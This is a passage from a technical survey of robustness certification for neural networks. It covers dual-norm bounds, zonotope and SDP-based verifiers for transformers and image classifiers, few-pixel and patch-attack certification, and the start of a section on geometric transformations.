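The attacker reaches this value by spending the whole budget on the entry with the largest weight. For the l2 ball, w·δ is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is lowest when δ has length ε and points in the opposite direction to w, which gives −ε‖w‖₂. For the l-infinity ball the lowest value is −ε Σᵢ |wᵢ|, as for any box. All three are cases of one formula:

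min w·x = w·x₀ − ε‖w‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The lq norm is called the dual of the lp norm. The l1 and l-infinity norms are dual to each other, and the l2 norm is its own dual. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality for every p ≥ 1.

For an image of 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, a linear function with all weights equal to 1 can fall by at most 0.1 over the l1 ball and 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 over the l2 ball. The smallest box around either ball lets every pixel change by 0.1, so over the box the function can fall by 78.4. If this function were a classifier's margin and equalled 3 at the original image, the classifier would be robust on both balls, but a verifier that started from the box could not prove it. How much the box overestimates the fall depends on how evenly the weights are spread. With a single non-zero weight of 1, the function can fall by at most 0.1 over either ball or the box.

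*GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how verifiers of the CROWN family use the formula. Once a bound depends only on the inputs, the verifier subtracts or adds ε‖a‖_q, where a holds the inputs' coefficients. Switching norms therefore takes one line of code.

### Multi-norm zonotopes

Zonotope-based verifiers need a larger change to handle l1 and l2 perturbations. Zonotopes have flat faces, so they cannot equal an l2 ball. The l1 ball is a zonotope in two dimensions, where it is a square standing on one corner, but in three dimensions it is an octahedron, and no zonotope has triangular faces.

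Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and precise certification of transformers*, introduced the multi-norm zonotope to remove this limit. Their verifier, DeepT, has two groups of error terms:

x = c + Aφ + Be, with ‖φ‖_p ≤ 1 and every eⱼ between −1 and 1.

The first group, φ, shares one budget, and the terms in e vary independently. An lp ball of radius ε is the case in which c is the original input, A is ε times the identity matrix and B is empty. By the dual-norm formula, coordinate i lies between

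cᵢ − ‖Aᵢ‖_q − ‖Bᵢ‖₁ and cᵢ + ‖Aᵢ‖_q + ‖Bᵢ‖₁,

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the i-th rows of the two matrices. Sums, subtractions and scalings are exact, as Bonaert and colleagues note, because they only change c, A and B. Non-linear operations add new terms to e.

DeepT verifies transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding, and updates the embeddings in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes a score for every pair of words, as the dot product of two vectors derived from their embeddings. The softmax function turns the scores v₁, …, vₙ into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these to form weighted sums of a third set of vectors. A verifier therefore has to multiply uncertain values by each other in both the dot products and the weighted sums, whereas in an ordinary network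 it only has to multiply them by fixed weights.

A product of two zonotopes consists of a constant, linear terms and products of error terms. For example, if x = 1 + 0.5φ₁ and y = 2 + 0.5φ₂, then

xy = 2 + φ₁ + 0.5φ₂ + 0.25φ₁φ₂.

The verifier can keep the constant and linear terms exactly. It bounds the last term by an interval, which it represents with a new error term. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary independently, the last term lies between −0.25 and 0.25. If they share an l2 budget of 1, |φ₁φ₂| is at most 0.5, so an interval half as wide is enough.

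Softmax takes several steps. Its i-th output can be written as

1 / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ − vᵢ),

which needs a subtraction, an exponential, a sum and a reciprocal. The subtraction is exact, so any error terms that raise all scores equally cancel. For the exponential and the reciprocal, the verifier encloses each curve in a strip between parallel lines, as DeepZ does for ReLU. The strip for the exponential should not extend below zero, since a reciprocal is undefined at zero. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, give the condition for ordinary zonotopes: on an interval from l to u, the lower line must touch the curve no further right than l + 1.

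### Certified radii for transformers

Researchers usually measure these verifiers by the certified radius, the largest ε for which the verifier finds a proof. They choose a word in a sentence, place an lp ball around its embedding and find the radius by binary search. Most points in such a ball are not the embedding of any word, so the radius is a poor measure of robustness to real text edits. DeepT also handled synonym replacements, however.

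Bonaert and colleagues reported that their verifier, *DeepT*, certified radii that were on average 28 times larger than the previous state of the art. The baseline in their published code is CROWN-BaF, a verifier from 2020. CROWN-BaF carries bounds backwards through most operations but forwards through attention, which is faster but less precise than carrying them backwards throughout. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepT is more efficient than the fully backward method but does not give better verification results. The factor of 28 is therefore an improvement over the faster, less precise of the two existing methods.

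Zhang and colleagues later ran both verifiers on transformers with 128-dimensional embeddings, trained on Yelp reviews. They also built a zonotope version of their own method, GaLileo. The table gives the average certified radii.

| Layers | Verifier | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | CROWN-BaF | 0.573 | 0.137 | 0.015 |
| 3 | DeepT | 0.795 | 0.194 | 0.021 |
| 3 | GaLileo with zonotopes | 0.863 | 0.216 | 0.023 |
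| 6 | CROWN-BaF | 0.022 | 0.0056 | 0.00058 |
| 6 | DeepT | 0.243 | 0.088 | 0.011 |
| 6 | GaLileo with zonotopes | 0.249 | 0.078 | 0.009 |
| 12 | DeepT | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.0028 |
| 12 | GaLileo with zonotopes | 0.205 | 0.068 | 0.0087 |

The figures for CROWN-BaF come from a separate experiment, so its comparison with DeepT is approximate. DeepT's radii are about 1.4 times as large as CROWN-BaF's at three layers and 11 to 19 times as large at six, which suggests that DeepT's advantage grows with depth. The radii still shrink quickly as layers are added, because each layer's approximation errors feed into the next.

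GaLileo differs in treating softmax as one function instead of a chain of simpler ones. Each softmax output rises with its own score and falls with all the others, so its extreme values occur at known corners of the box of possible scores. Zhang and colleagues use this to construct linear bounds for the whole function. The version without zonotopes gave radii 1.00 to 2.91 times as large as CROWN-BaF's in about the same time.

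More recent work has concentrated on the dot products. If x is at least l₁ and y is at least l₂, then (x − l₁)(y − l₂) cannot be negative, which gives the linear lower bound

xy ≥ l₂x + l₁y − l₁l₂.

The upper ends of the two ranges give a second lower bound in the same way, and any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid. Huang and colleagues adjust the weights by gradient descent for each verification problem. On three-layer Yelp models, this raised the average l2 radius from 0.130 to 0.142, but checking one radius took up to 100 seconds instead of 21. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still name dot products as a reason transformers are extremely difficult to verify.

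All of these models are small. Zhang and colleagues also followed earlier work in removing the division by the standard deviation from the normalisation layers to make certification easier. The radii therefore do not carry over to standard transformers.

### Why an exact input ball is not enough

A verifier can represent the l2 ball exactly at the input and still lose most of the benefit at the first ReLU. Take 784 inputs in the l2 ball of radius 0.1 around zero, and let the network compute

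s = max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x₇₈₄).

The largest possible value of s is 2.8, which the attacker reaches by raising every input by 0.1/28. Each input on its own can lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, so linear bound propagation uses the upper line for that range:

max(0, xᵢ) ≤ 0.5xᵢ + 0.05.

Adding up the 784 lines gives s ≤ 0.5(x₁ + … + x₇₈₄) + 39.2. By the dual-norm formula, the first term is at most 1.4 over the ball, so the bound is 40.6. Using the box throughout would give 78.4. Using the exact input ball roughly halves that, but the result is still 14.5 times the true maximum.

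The problem comes from the constant 39.2. The verifier chooses each line without regard to the other inputs, and the line must be valid when its own input is −0.1 or 0.1. The sum of the lines is therefore valid on the whole box, including corners 28 times further from the centre than the ball extends. In the ball, only one input at a time can be as far from zero as 0.1, because that uses the entire perturbation budget. A multi-norm zonotope that uses DeepZ's rule for ReLU also gives 40.6, because it adds an independent error term for every neuron.

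Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *SDP-CROWN* that linear bound propagation performs poorly on l2 balls because it constructs its ReLU bounds from a box. If the input set is a box, the usual bounds are essentially the best that a verifier can choose for each neuron separately. The verifier has to enclose any other input set in a box before it can construct them.

### SDP-CROWN

Semidefinite programming (SDP), a type of convex optimisation over matrices, can track how neurons vary together. Earlier SDP verifiers used a matrix with an entry for every pair of neurons, and their running time grew roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues consider them impractical above about 10,000 neurons. SDP-CROWN instead takes the slopes from ordinary linear bound propagation and uses the ball to recalculate only the constant term.

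Suppose that the verifier wants a lower bound of the form g·x + h on c·ReLU(x), where ReLU acts on each entry of x. The best constant h is the minimum of c·ReLU(x) − g·x over the ball. For any λ > 0 and any x in the ball,

c·ReLU(x) − g·x ≥ c·ReLU(x) − g·x + (λ/2)(‖x − x₀‖₂² − ε²),

because the added term is never positive there. The right-hand side is a sum of separate functions of x₁, x₂ and so on, so the verifier can minimise each one by hand. This gives

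h = −½ [λ(ε² − ‖x₀‖₂²) + (1/λ) Σᵢ mᵢ²], with mᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λx₀ᵢ, gᵢ + λx₀ᵢ, 0).

Chiu and colleagues derive the same formula from the SDP. It adds only one new parameter per layer, λ, which couples the neurons. Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient ascent along with the slopes.

For a ball centred at zero, the best λ gives h = −ε‖m‖₂. In the example, bounding s from above means bounding −s from below, so every cᵢ is −1, and every gᵢ and mᵢ is −0.5. The constant falls from 39.2 to 0.1 × 14 = 1.4, and the bound on s becomes 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8, which is exact.

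The constant is smaller by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. Chiu and colleagues prove that the gain can be as large as √n for a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For deeper networks and other centres, the evidence is experimental. They tested nine networks on the first 200 test images of MNIST or CIFAR-10. The table shows certified accuracy for five of them, as a percentage of all 200 images, including misclassified ones. The "attack" column gives the percentage of images still classified correctly under a gradient-based attack, which is an upper limit on certified accuracy. The last column gives results for a simpler method, explained below, that multiplies the norms of the layers.

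| Network | l2 radius | Attack | SDP-CROWN | β-CROWN | α-CROWN | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 1.0 | 54 | 32.5 | 36 | 1.5 | 29 |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 0.3 | 84 | 79.5 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A | 24/255 | 55.5 | 49 | 20 | 7.5 | 39 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 24/255 | 47 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 36.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 8/255 | 72.5 | 63.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

The CIFAR-10 version of ConvLarge has about 65,000 neurons, and SDP-CROWN took an average of 73 seconds per image on it. β-CROWN, which splits unstable neurons into cases, took 289 seconds and certified far fewer images. Two other verifiers added constraints derived from the l2 ball but certified only 6 per cent of images.

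The exception is the smallest network, the MLP, where three verifiers that split neurons did better than SDP-CROWN. A full SDP verifier certified 53 per cent there, almost the upper limit, but it took about 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other eight networks.

Chiu and colleagues retrained all nine networks to keep the product of the layer norms small. On the MNIST version of ConvLarge, that product alone certifies 77 per cent of the images, so SDP-CROWN adds only 2.5 percentage points. The results therefore do not show how well SDP-CROWN would work on networks trained without this constraint.

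### Why l1 balls need their own relaxation

The mismatch with the box is worse for l1 balls. The corners of the box around an l1 ball have an l1 norm of nε, so the bound can be loose by a factor of n, compared with √n for l2 balls. In the example above, s can rise to only 0.1 over the l1 ball of radius 0.1, but linear bound propagation with the exact input ball gives an upper bound of 0.05 + 39.2 = 39.25.

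An l1 ball lies inside the l2 ball of the same radius, so any proof for the l2 ball also covers the l1 ball. But the resulting bound is 2.8, still 28 times too high. Chiu and colleagues mention that their theorem extends to sets such as ellipsoids, but this does not help here because the smallest ellipsoid around an l1 ball is that same l2 ball.

A tighter relaxation has to use the l1 norm itself. For a ball centred at zero, the dual norm provides one. Each entry xᵢ contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ)|xᵢ| to c·ReLU(x) − g·x if it is positive and gᵢ|xᵢ| if it is negative, and neither is less than mᵢ|xᵢ|. The total is therefore at least −ε maxᵢ |mᵢ|. In the example this constant is −0.05, and the bound on s becomes 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, which is exact. For other centres, a verifier can add the term λ(‖x − x₀‖₁ − ε) with a large enough λ, and the minimisation again separates into one small problem per entry.

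### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

The product of norms in the table belongs to a different approach, which limits how fast a network's output can change. A function f is L-Lipschitz in the l2 norm if

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂ for all x and x′.

Suppose that the highest score at x exceeds the second highest by m. If the input moves by at most ε, the list of scores moves by at most Lε. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 Lε, because the vector with entries 1 and −1 that computes the difference has length √2. No other class can overtake the first as long as

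ε < m / (√2 L).

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) generalizes the certificate to lp norms by replacing √2 with 2^((p−1)/p). For l1 this factor is 1, but L must be a Lipschitz constant in the l1 norm.

A simple way to find L is to multiply the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and ReLU never increases the distance between two points. The product is usually too large because the direction one layer stretches most is usually not the direction the next layer stretches most.

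For example, the small network from the first section has margin 1.5 − h₁ + 2h₂, which equals 0.8 at the point (0.3, 0.4). The first layer has spectral norm √2, and the weights (−1, 2) in the margin have length √5, so the margin changes by at most √10 ≈ 3.16 per unit of distance. This certifies an l2 radius of 0.8/3.16 ≈ 0.25. The nearest point where the margin is zero is (0.7, 0.8), at a distance of about 0.57, so the certified radius is less than half the true one.

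Developers can reduce this loss by training networks with a small L from the start. Certification then takes almost no time, because L is the same for every input and an ordinary run of the network gives the margin. Randomised smoothing, another common method for l2 balls, must run the network many times for each input.

The difference in speed matters most for large outputs. Massena and colleagues built Lipschitz networks for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and tested them on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. These networks compute certificates for 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images in less than 0.1 seconds, around 600 times faster than smoothing with comparable certificates.

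The certificate also accounts for the attacker having a single l2 budget, ε, for all pixels. Each pixel's prediction has its own certified radius Rᵢ. To change several predictions at once, the attacker has to move several parts of the output, and the squares of these movements add up, so the attacker can change a group of predictions only if the sum of their Rᵢ² is at most ε². If 100 pixels each have a radius of 0.1 and ε is 0.5, the attacker could change any one prediction, but no more than 25 together. To find the worst case, the program sorts the pixels by radius, smallest first, and adds up the squared radii until the sum exceeds ε². The result is pessimistic because it allows every output change of length Lε, including changes that no altered image produces.

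Transformers are difficult for this approach too. Standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant, because its scores are products of two quantities that both grow with the input. *LipShiFT*, a 2025 paper on certifiably robust vision transformers, calls tight Lipschitz bounds for such networks a significant challenge. It starts from ShiftViT, which replaces attention with a fixed shift of data between neighbouring parts of the image.

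## How can changes to a few pixels or one patch be certified?

The l1 and l2 balls limit the total size of a change, so they describe a sticker or a few bright dots poorly: such changes are large but affect few pixels. The l0 ball limits the number of changed pixels instead, and lets each of them take any allowed value:

π(x₀) = {x : xᵢ ≠ x₀ᵢ for at most t pixels, and aᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every i}.

Here x₀ is the original image and [aᵢ, bᵢ] is the allowed range of pixel i, usually [0, 1]. In a colour image, an attacker who controls a pixel can normally change all three of its colour values, which counts as one change.

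### The shape of the l0 ball

Once the attacker has chosen which t pixels to change, the reachable images form a flat piece with t dimensions. The l0 ball is the union of these pieces, one for each choice of pixels. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 1.56 × 10¹⁰ pieces for t = 4 and 2.4 × 10¹² for t = 5. At a millisecond per piece, a verifier would take six months to check one image for t = 4.

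Enclosing all the pieces in one box does not work, because any pixel could change and the box must therefore allow every pixel its full range. Even for t = 1, the box contains every possible image, and no useful classifier gives them all the same label.

The tightest convex enclosure is much smaller. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, worked out its exact shape. They measure how far each pixel has moved as a fraction of the distance available in that direction:

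δᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)/(bᵢ − x₀ᵢ) if the pixel becomes brighter,

δᵢ(x) = (x₀ᵢ − xᵢ)/(x₀ᵢ − aᵢ) if it becomes darker, and 0 if it stays the same.

For a pixel with original value 0.2 and range [0, 1], brightening to 0.6 and darkening to 0.1 both give δ = 0.5. The points with δ₁ + … + δₙ ≤ t form a polytope like an l1 ball, but stretched by different amounts in different directions. By the theorem, the convex hull of the l0 ball is the part of this polytope inside the box.

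For example, if a two-pixel image has original values (0.2, 0.5) and t = 1, the l0 ball is a cross whose arms end at (0, 0.5), (1, 0.5), (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 1). Its hull is the quadrilateral with these corners. The hull also contains points such as (0.6, 0.75), where both pixels have moved halfway to 1.

One half of the proof is short. Every image in the l0 ball lies in the box and has at most t non-zero values of δ, none above 1, so their sum is at most t and the image also lies in the polytope. The box and the polytope are both convex, so their intersection contains the ball's convex hull as well.

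For the other half, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen use the fact that a closed and bounded convex set is the convex hull of its extreme points, the points that are not midpoints between two others in the set. They show that every extreme point of the intersection belongs to the l0 ball. If a point has a pixel with δ strictly between 0 and 1 and the sum of all δ is below t, that pixel can move slightly in both directions without leaving the set, so the point is a midpoint. If the sum equals t, which is a whole number, a second pixel must also have a fractional δ. Raising either δ slightly and lowering the other by the same amount keeps the sum at t, so the point is again a midpoint. At an extreme point, every δ must therefore be 0 or 1. At most t of them can be 1, so at most t pixels have changed.

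The theorem extends to colour images if δᵢ is the largest of the fractions for the pixel's three colour values.

### Adding up the t largest effects

A verifier based on linear bounds needs the minimum of a linear function w·x over the l0 ball. The most that pixel i alone can lower the function is

eᵢ = max(wᵢ(x₀ᵢ − aᵢ), wᵢ(x₀ᵢ − bᵢ)).

The attacker can use at most t of these effects and will choose the largest, so

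min w·x = w·x₀ − (the sum of the t largest eᵢ).

For a colour pixel, the verifier first adds up the effects of the three colour values. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, had already used this idea for greyscale images with values between 0 and 1. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen generalised it to any value ranges and to colour images. A linear function has the same minimum over a set and over the set's convex hull, so no convex enclosure can give a better bound for the same function.

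Suppose four pixels can lower a margin by 5, 3, 2 and 2, and at most t = 2 of them may change. The margin can fall by 5 + 3 = 8 over the l0 ball and its hull, by 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12 over the box, and by 2 × 5 = 10 over the l1-like polytope. The polytope allows 10 because, without the box, one pixel can use the whole budget and move twice as far as its range allows. If the original margin is 9, only the hull's bound proves robustness.

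The difference between 8 and 10 is surprising in view of the volumes. If k pixels may change and the box has volume V, the polytope has volume V tᵏ/k!. The hull's volume is this number multiplied by

1 − C(k, 1)(1 − 1/t)ᵏ + C(k, 2)(1 − 2/t)ᵏ − …, with t terms in total,

where C(k, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the k pixels. For t = 2 the factor is 1 − k/2ᵏ. With 20 pixels, the polytope is then only about 0.002 per cent larger than the hull, while the box is 2.3 trillion times larger.

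The polytope's extra volume lies in thin spikes, where one pixel has moved beyond its range. As the number of pixels grows, the spikes' share of the volume shrinks towards zero, but their length does not. A linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner, and the tips of the spikes are corners, so its bound depends on how far the polytope extends in one direction, not on how much volume lies there.

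The box can even give a tighter bound than the polytope. In a small example by Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 7x₃, where each input ranges from −1 to 1 and two of the three may change. The neuron's lower bound is −10.6 over the hull, −12 over the box and −19.15 over the polytope. They also tested the methods on three image networks, using randomly chosen groups of up to 200 pixels. For t above 4, the box succeeded more often than the polytope, and the hull never did worse than the box.

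### One changed pixel can defeat a verifier

Even with the exact minimum at the input, the bound can still be loose at the ReLUs, as it can for l1 and l2 balls. If one input to the sum of 784 ReLUs used for those balls changes from 0 to any value between −1 and 1, the sum is at most 1. But any input could be the one that changes, so the verifier has to use a loose upper line for every ReLU, and its bound is 392.5.

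Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the method on the first 100 test images for each of eight networks, letting the attacker change any one pixel. On a fully connected MNIST network, they used the new bound to certify 94 of the 97 images on which the network was robust. On four convolutional MNIST networks, they certified 57 of 93, 43 of 94, 36 of 95 and none of 94. On two networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and one for CIFAR-10, they certified none.

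Treating each pixel as a separate case removes this loss in the example. In each case only one input can change, so the other 783 ReLUs have fixed outputs and the bound on the sum is 1. There are 784 cases if one pixel can change, but billions if four can.

### Covering designs

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*, reduced the number of cases by verifying many choices of pixels together. If a network is robust when all pixels in a group of 40 may change, it is also robust when any four of them change, so one proof covers 91,390 choices of four pixels. Their verifier, Calzone, was to their knowledge the first sound and complete verifier for l0 balls.

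The groups have to include every possible choice of t pixels. A covering design is a collection of groups of equal size with this property. For example, the following seven groups of three cover all 21 pairs of seven pixels:

{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}.

A verifier can check seven groups instead of 21 pairs. For each group, it uses a box in which the group's pixels vary over their full range and all other pixels are fixed. Such a box is an ordinary input for a verifier designed for l-infinity balls.

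A group may fail verification even if the network is robust to changes of t pixels, because the box lets the whole group change at once. Calzone then covers the failed group with smaller groups and verifies those. If a group of only t pixels fails, Calzone passes it to a solver for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), an exact method that represents the two cases of each unstable ReLU with a 0-1 variable. The solver either proves the group robust or returns an adversarial example, so Calzone is complete.

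A group of 80 pixels contains about 1.58 million sets of four pixels, 17 times as many as a group of 40, so a covering with larger groups can need far fewer of them. But larger groups are harder to prove robust, and each failure creates more work. Calzone tests random groups of different sizes to estimate how often proofs succeed and how long they take. It then uses these estimates to calculate the sequence of sizes with the lowest expected total time.

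Calzone handled up to five changed pixels, usually within a few minutes and within a few hours for the hardest cases. MILP alone was already too slow for three pixels. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduced CoVerD, which allows groups of different sizes in the same covering. CoVerD chooses a covering by predicting how many groups of each size each candidate would contain.

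Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then replaced the box for each group with an l0 ball restricted to that group. In a group of 80 pixels with t = 4, the verifier adds up the four largest effects instead of all 80. More of the large groups pass, so CoVerD needs fewer groups. On its hardest benchmarks, the new bound sped CoVerD up by a factor of 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

These tests used eight GPUs and a limit of five hours per image. On a small convolutional MNIST network with five changed pixels, CoVerD timed out on the third test image in all three runs, but with the new bound it finished in about 73 minutes. The gain was much smaller on the largest MNIST network, where verifying the same image against three changed pixels took 216 minutes instead of 252. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions finished within minutes.

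### Fixing only some of the changed pixels

Calzone and CoVerD require all the changed pixels to lie in one group. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this condition. Each case in its verifier consists of a group S and a number l, and at most t − l changed pixels may lie outside S. The group can therefore be small and still allow changes anywhere else in the image.

FocusBranch bounds a linear function by adding the l largest effects inside S to the t − l largest effects among all remaining pixels. In the example with effects 5, 3, 2 and 2, if S contains the last two pixels and l is 1, the margin can fall by 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 8 over the whole l0 ball.

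For four changed pixels in an MNIST image, FocusBranch can start with 784 cases. In each, one particular pixel may change along with up to three others. If a case fails, the verifier splits it into 783 smaller ones by specifying a second pixel that may change. A pair needs no separate check if the case for either of its pixels has already passed. FocusBranch can also start with large groups of pixels and split them using covering designs, as CoVerD does. FocusBranch first tests a sample of cases, then picks the starting point with the shortest predicted time.

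The table shows results for three of the 13 networks. Each was tested on 100 images, including any it misclassified, so the numbers are also percentages. "Not broken" is the number of correctly classified images for which an attack found no adversarial example within the budget. Both verifiers had 30 minutes per image.

| Network | Correct | t | Not broken | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the new bound |
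|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 99 | 3 | 91 | 91 | 91 |
| | | 5 | 68 | 47 | 9 |
| | | 6 | 59 | 13 | 2 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 94 | 3 | 84 | 84 | 84 |
| | | 5 | 67 | 67 | 64 |
| | | 6 | 62 | 55 | 36 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 86 | 3 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| | | 5 | 54 | 32 | 6 |
| | | 6 | 47 | 4 | 0 |

Across 11 networks with five changed pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of the 740 cases that the attack had not broken. CoVerD proved 375 with the new bound and 100 in its original form. Part of this gap comes from the short time limit, since CoVerD's developers had allowed five hours. FocusBranch also processes many cases at once on a GPU, which CoVerD cannot do. This parallel processing accounts for much of FocusBranch's advantage on convolutional networks, because there it less often chose a starting point unavailable to CoVerD.

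The networks are still small, and the largest has about 35,000 neurons. Deng and colleagues tested it on only ten images, with three pixels changed, and proved eight of nine cases within an hour each. FocusBranch is also slow to find adversarial examples, so they recommend running an attack first.

### Patches

A patch attack changes many more pixels, but the set of possible changes is simpler because the pixels must lie next to each other. A 5 × 5 patch fits on a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image in 28 × 28 = 784 positions, whereas there are about 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 25 pixels freely. For each position, the altered images form a box in which the covered pixels can take any valid value and the others are fixed. The perturbation set is therefore a union of 784 boxes, which an ordinary verifier can check one at a time without approximating the input set.

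For a linear function, the verifier adds up the pixel effects inside each possible patch position and takes the largest total. If four pixels in a row have effects 5, 2, 3 and 2, and a patch covers two neighbouring pixels, the three positions give totals of 7, 5 and 5, so the margin can fall by at most 7. An attacker who could choose any two pixels could lower it by 8.

Chiang and colleagues used interval bounds in what they describe as the first certified defence against patches. They first found that most defences that clean up an image before classification could easily be broken by attackers who knew how they worked. They then trained networks on interval bounds over the possible patches, so that the same bounds could prove robustness. Because every possible patch position adds work to each training step, they also developed faster training methods. The trained networks resisted patches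 of other shapes surprisingly well. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) reports that this method's certified accuracy was higher than the accuracy two of the earlier defences achieved under actual attacks.

Interval bounds are loose, however. Most later defences change how the system classifies an image instead of bounding neurons. They rely on the patch leaving most of the image untouched.

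### Voting and masking

One approach, derandomised smoothing, classifies many small parts of the image separately and takes a vote. For example, a CIFAR-10 image whose left and right edges are joined has 32 overlapping vertical strips, each four pixels wide. A patch five pixels wide touches at most eight strips, so it can move at most eight votes from the leading class to another. A lead of more than 16 votes therefore guarantees the result. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that the method achieved much higher certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 than interval bounds. It also worked on ImageNet, whose images are much larger.

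*PatchCleanser* (2021) instead uses masks that leave most of the image visible. The masks are large enough and close enough together for at least one to hide the whole patch, wherever it is. The system first classifies the image under each mask and returns the answer if all agree. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority answer and adds every other mask to it in turn. If a minority answer stays the same under every added mask, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

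The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every mask and every pair of masks. To see why this is enough, let M be a mask that hides the patch. Under M, the attacked image is identical to the clean one whatever the patch contains, so the answer is correct and stays correct when the system adds a second mask. If a wrong answer has the majority, the correct answer under M survives the second round. A wrong minority answer cannot survive, because one of the added masks is M, which restores the correct answer.

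This makes the certificate independent of the network's architecture, but it takes many runs of the network. With 36 masks, there are 36 images with one mask and 630 with two, or 666 in total. The network must also classify masked images correctly. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4 per cent of the image. With two normally trained networks, PatchCleanser certified only 1.7 and 4.8 per cent of the images, because the networks often misclassified masked signs. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5 and 60.0 per cent, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each network came from a single training run, so the variation between runs was not measured.

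Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, aim to avoid the second round by arranging the masks so that at least k of them hide any given patch. A mask of width M hides a patch of width p whenever the patch's centre lies in an interval of length M − p. Covering a row of length L once therefore takes at least L/(M − p) masks, rounded up. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks rather than to its square. Lyu and colleagues report certified accuracy up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's.

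When the answers differ, CertMask returns a class that appears exactly k times, assuming that these answers come from the k masks that hide the patch. But a patch could conceivably cause exactly k of the other masked images to be assigned the same wrong class, which CertMask would then return. The guarantee holds only if the certificate excludes this possibility, so the comparison needs some caution.

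A weaker guarantee needs only one round of masking. If the network classifies a clean image correctly under every mask, it will also classify at least one masked version of the attacked image correctly. The system can raise an alarm whenever any masked prediction differs from the unmasked one, so a patch cannot cause an undetected error. But the system may be unable to identify the correct class, and it can raise false alarms on clean images. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) compared such guarantees with the results of actual attacks. For three masking methods, the guaranteed rate was much closer to the measured success rate on ImageNet than on traffic signs.

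Proofs for voting and masking apply to the whole procedure, and the network inside it may still be vulnerable on its own. The proofs also start from a clean image, which a deployed system may never receive. *MRCert* (2026) therefore adds a measure for images that already contain a patch. Among the patched images that the unprotected network misclassifies, it measures the share for which the defence both restores the correct class and certifies it.

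## How are rotation, scaling and translation turned into linear bounds?

Unlike few-pixel and patch changes, a rotation changes almost every pixel, but a single angle determines all the changes. A verifier based on linear bounds can use this if it has two linear functions of the angle for each pixel, one never above the pixel's value and one never below it. Such functions are hard to find because the pixel's value depends on the angle through sines, cosines and averages of neighbouring pixels.

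### The value of a transformed pixel

A program that rotates an image works backwards. For each pixel of the new image, it calculates which point of the original the rotation moves there. With coordinates measured from the centre of the image, the pixel at (x, y) comes from the following point:

- rotation by θ: (x cos θ + y sin θ, y cos θ − x sin θ)
- translation by (a, b): (x − a, y − b)
- scaling by a factor s: (x/s, y/s)
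- horizontal shearing by m: (x − my, y)

This calculation is the inverse map, T⁻¹. The point usually lies between the original pixels, so the program has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation, the most common choice, takes a weighted average of the surrounding pixels:

I(u, v) = Σ pₖₗ · max(0, 1 − |u − k|) · max(0, 1 − |v − l|),

where pₖₗ is the original value of the pixel at (k, l) and the sum runs over all pixels. At most four terms differ from zero. For the point (2.3, 5.6), the pixels at (2, 5), (3, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 6) have weights 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18, which add up to 1.

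The last step adjusts the contrast by a factor α and the brightness by an amount β. The complete formula, as Balunović, Baader and colleagues, in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, write it, is

new value at (x, y) = α · I(T⁻¹(x, y)) + β.

Some versions also clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. The program combines a rotation with a scaling by composing the two inverse maps and interpolating only once.

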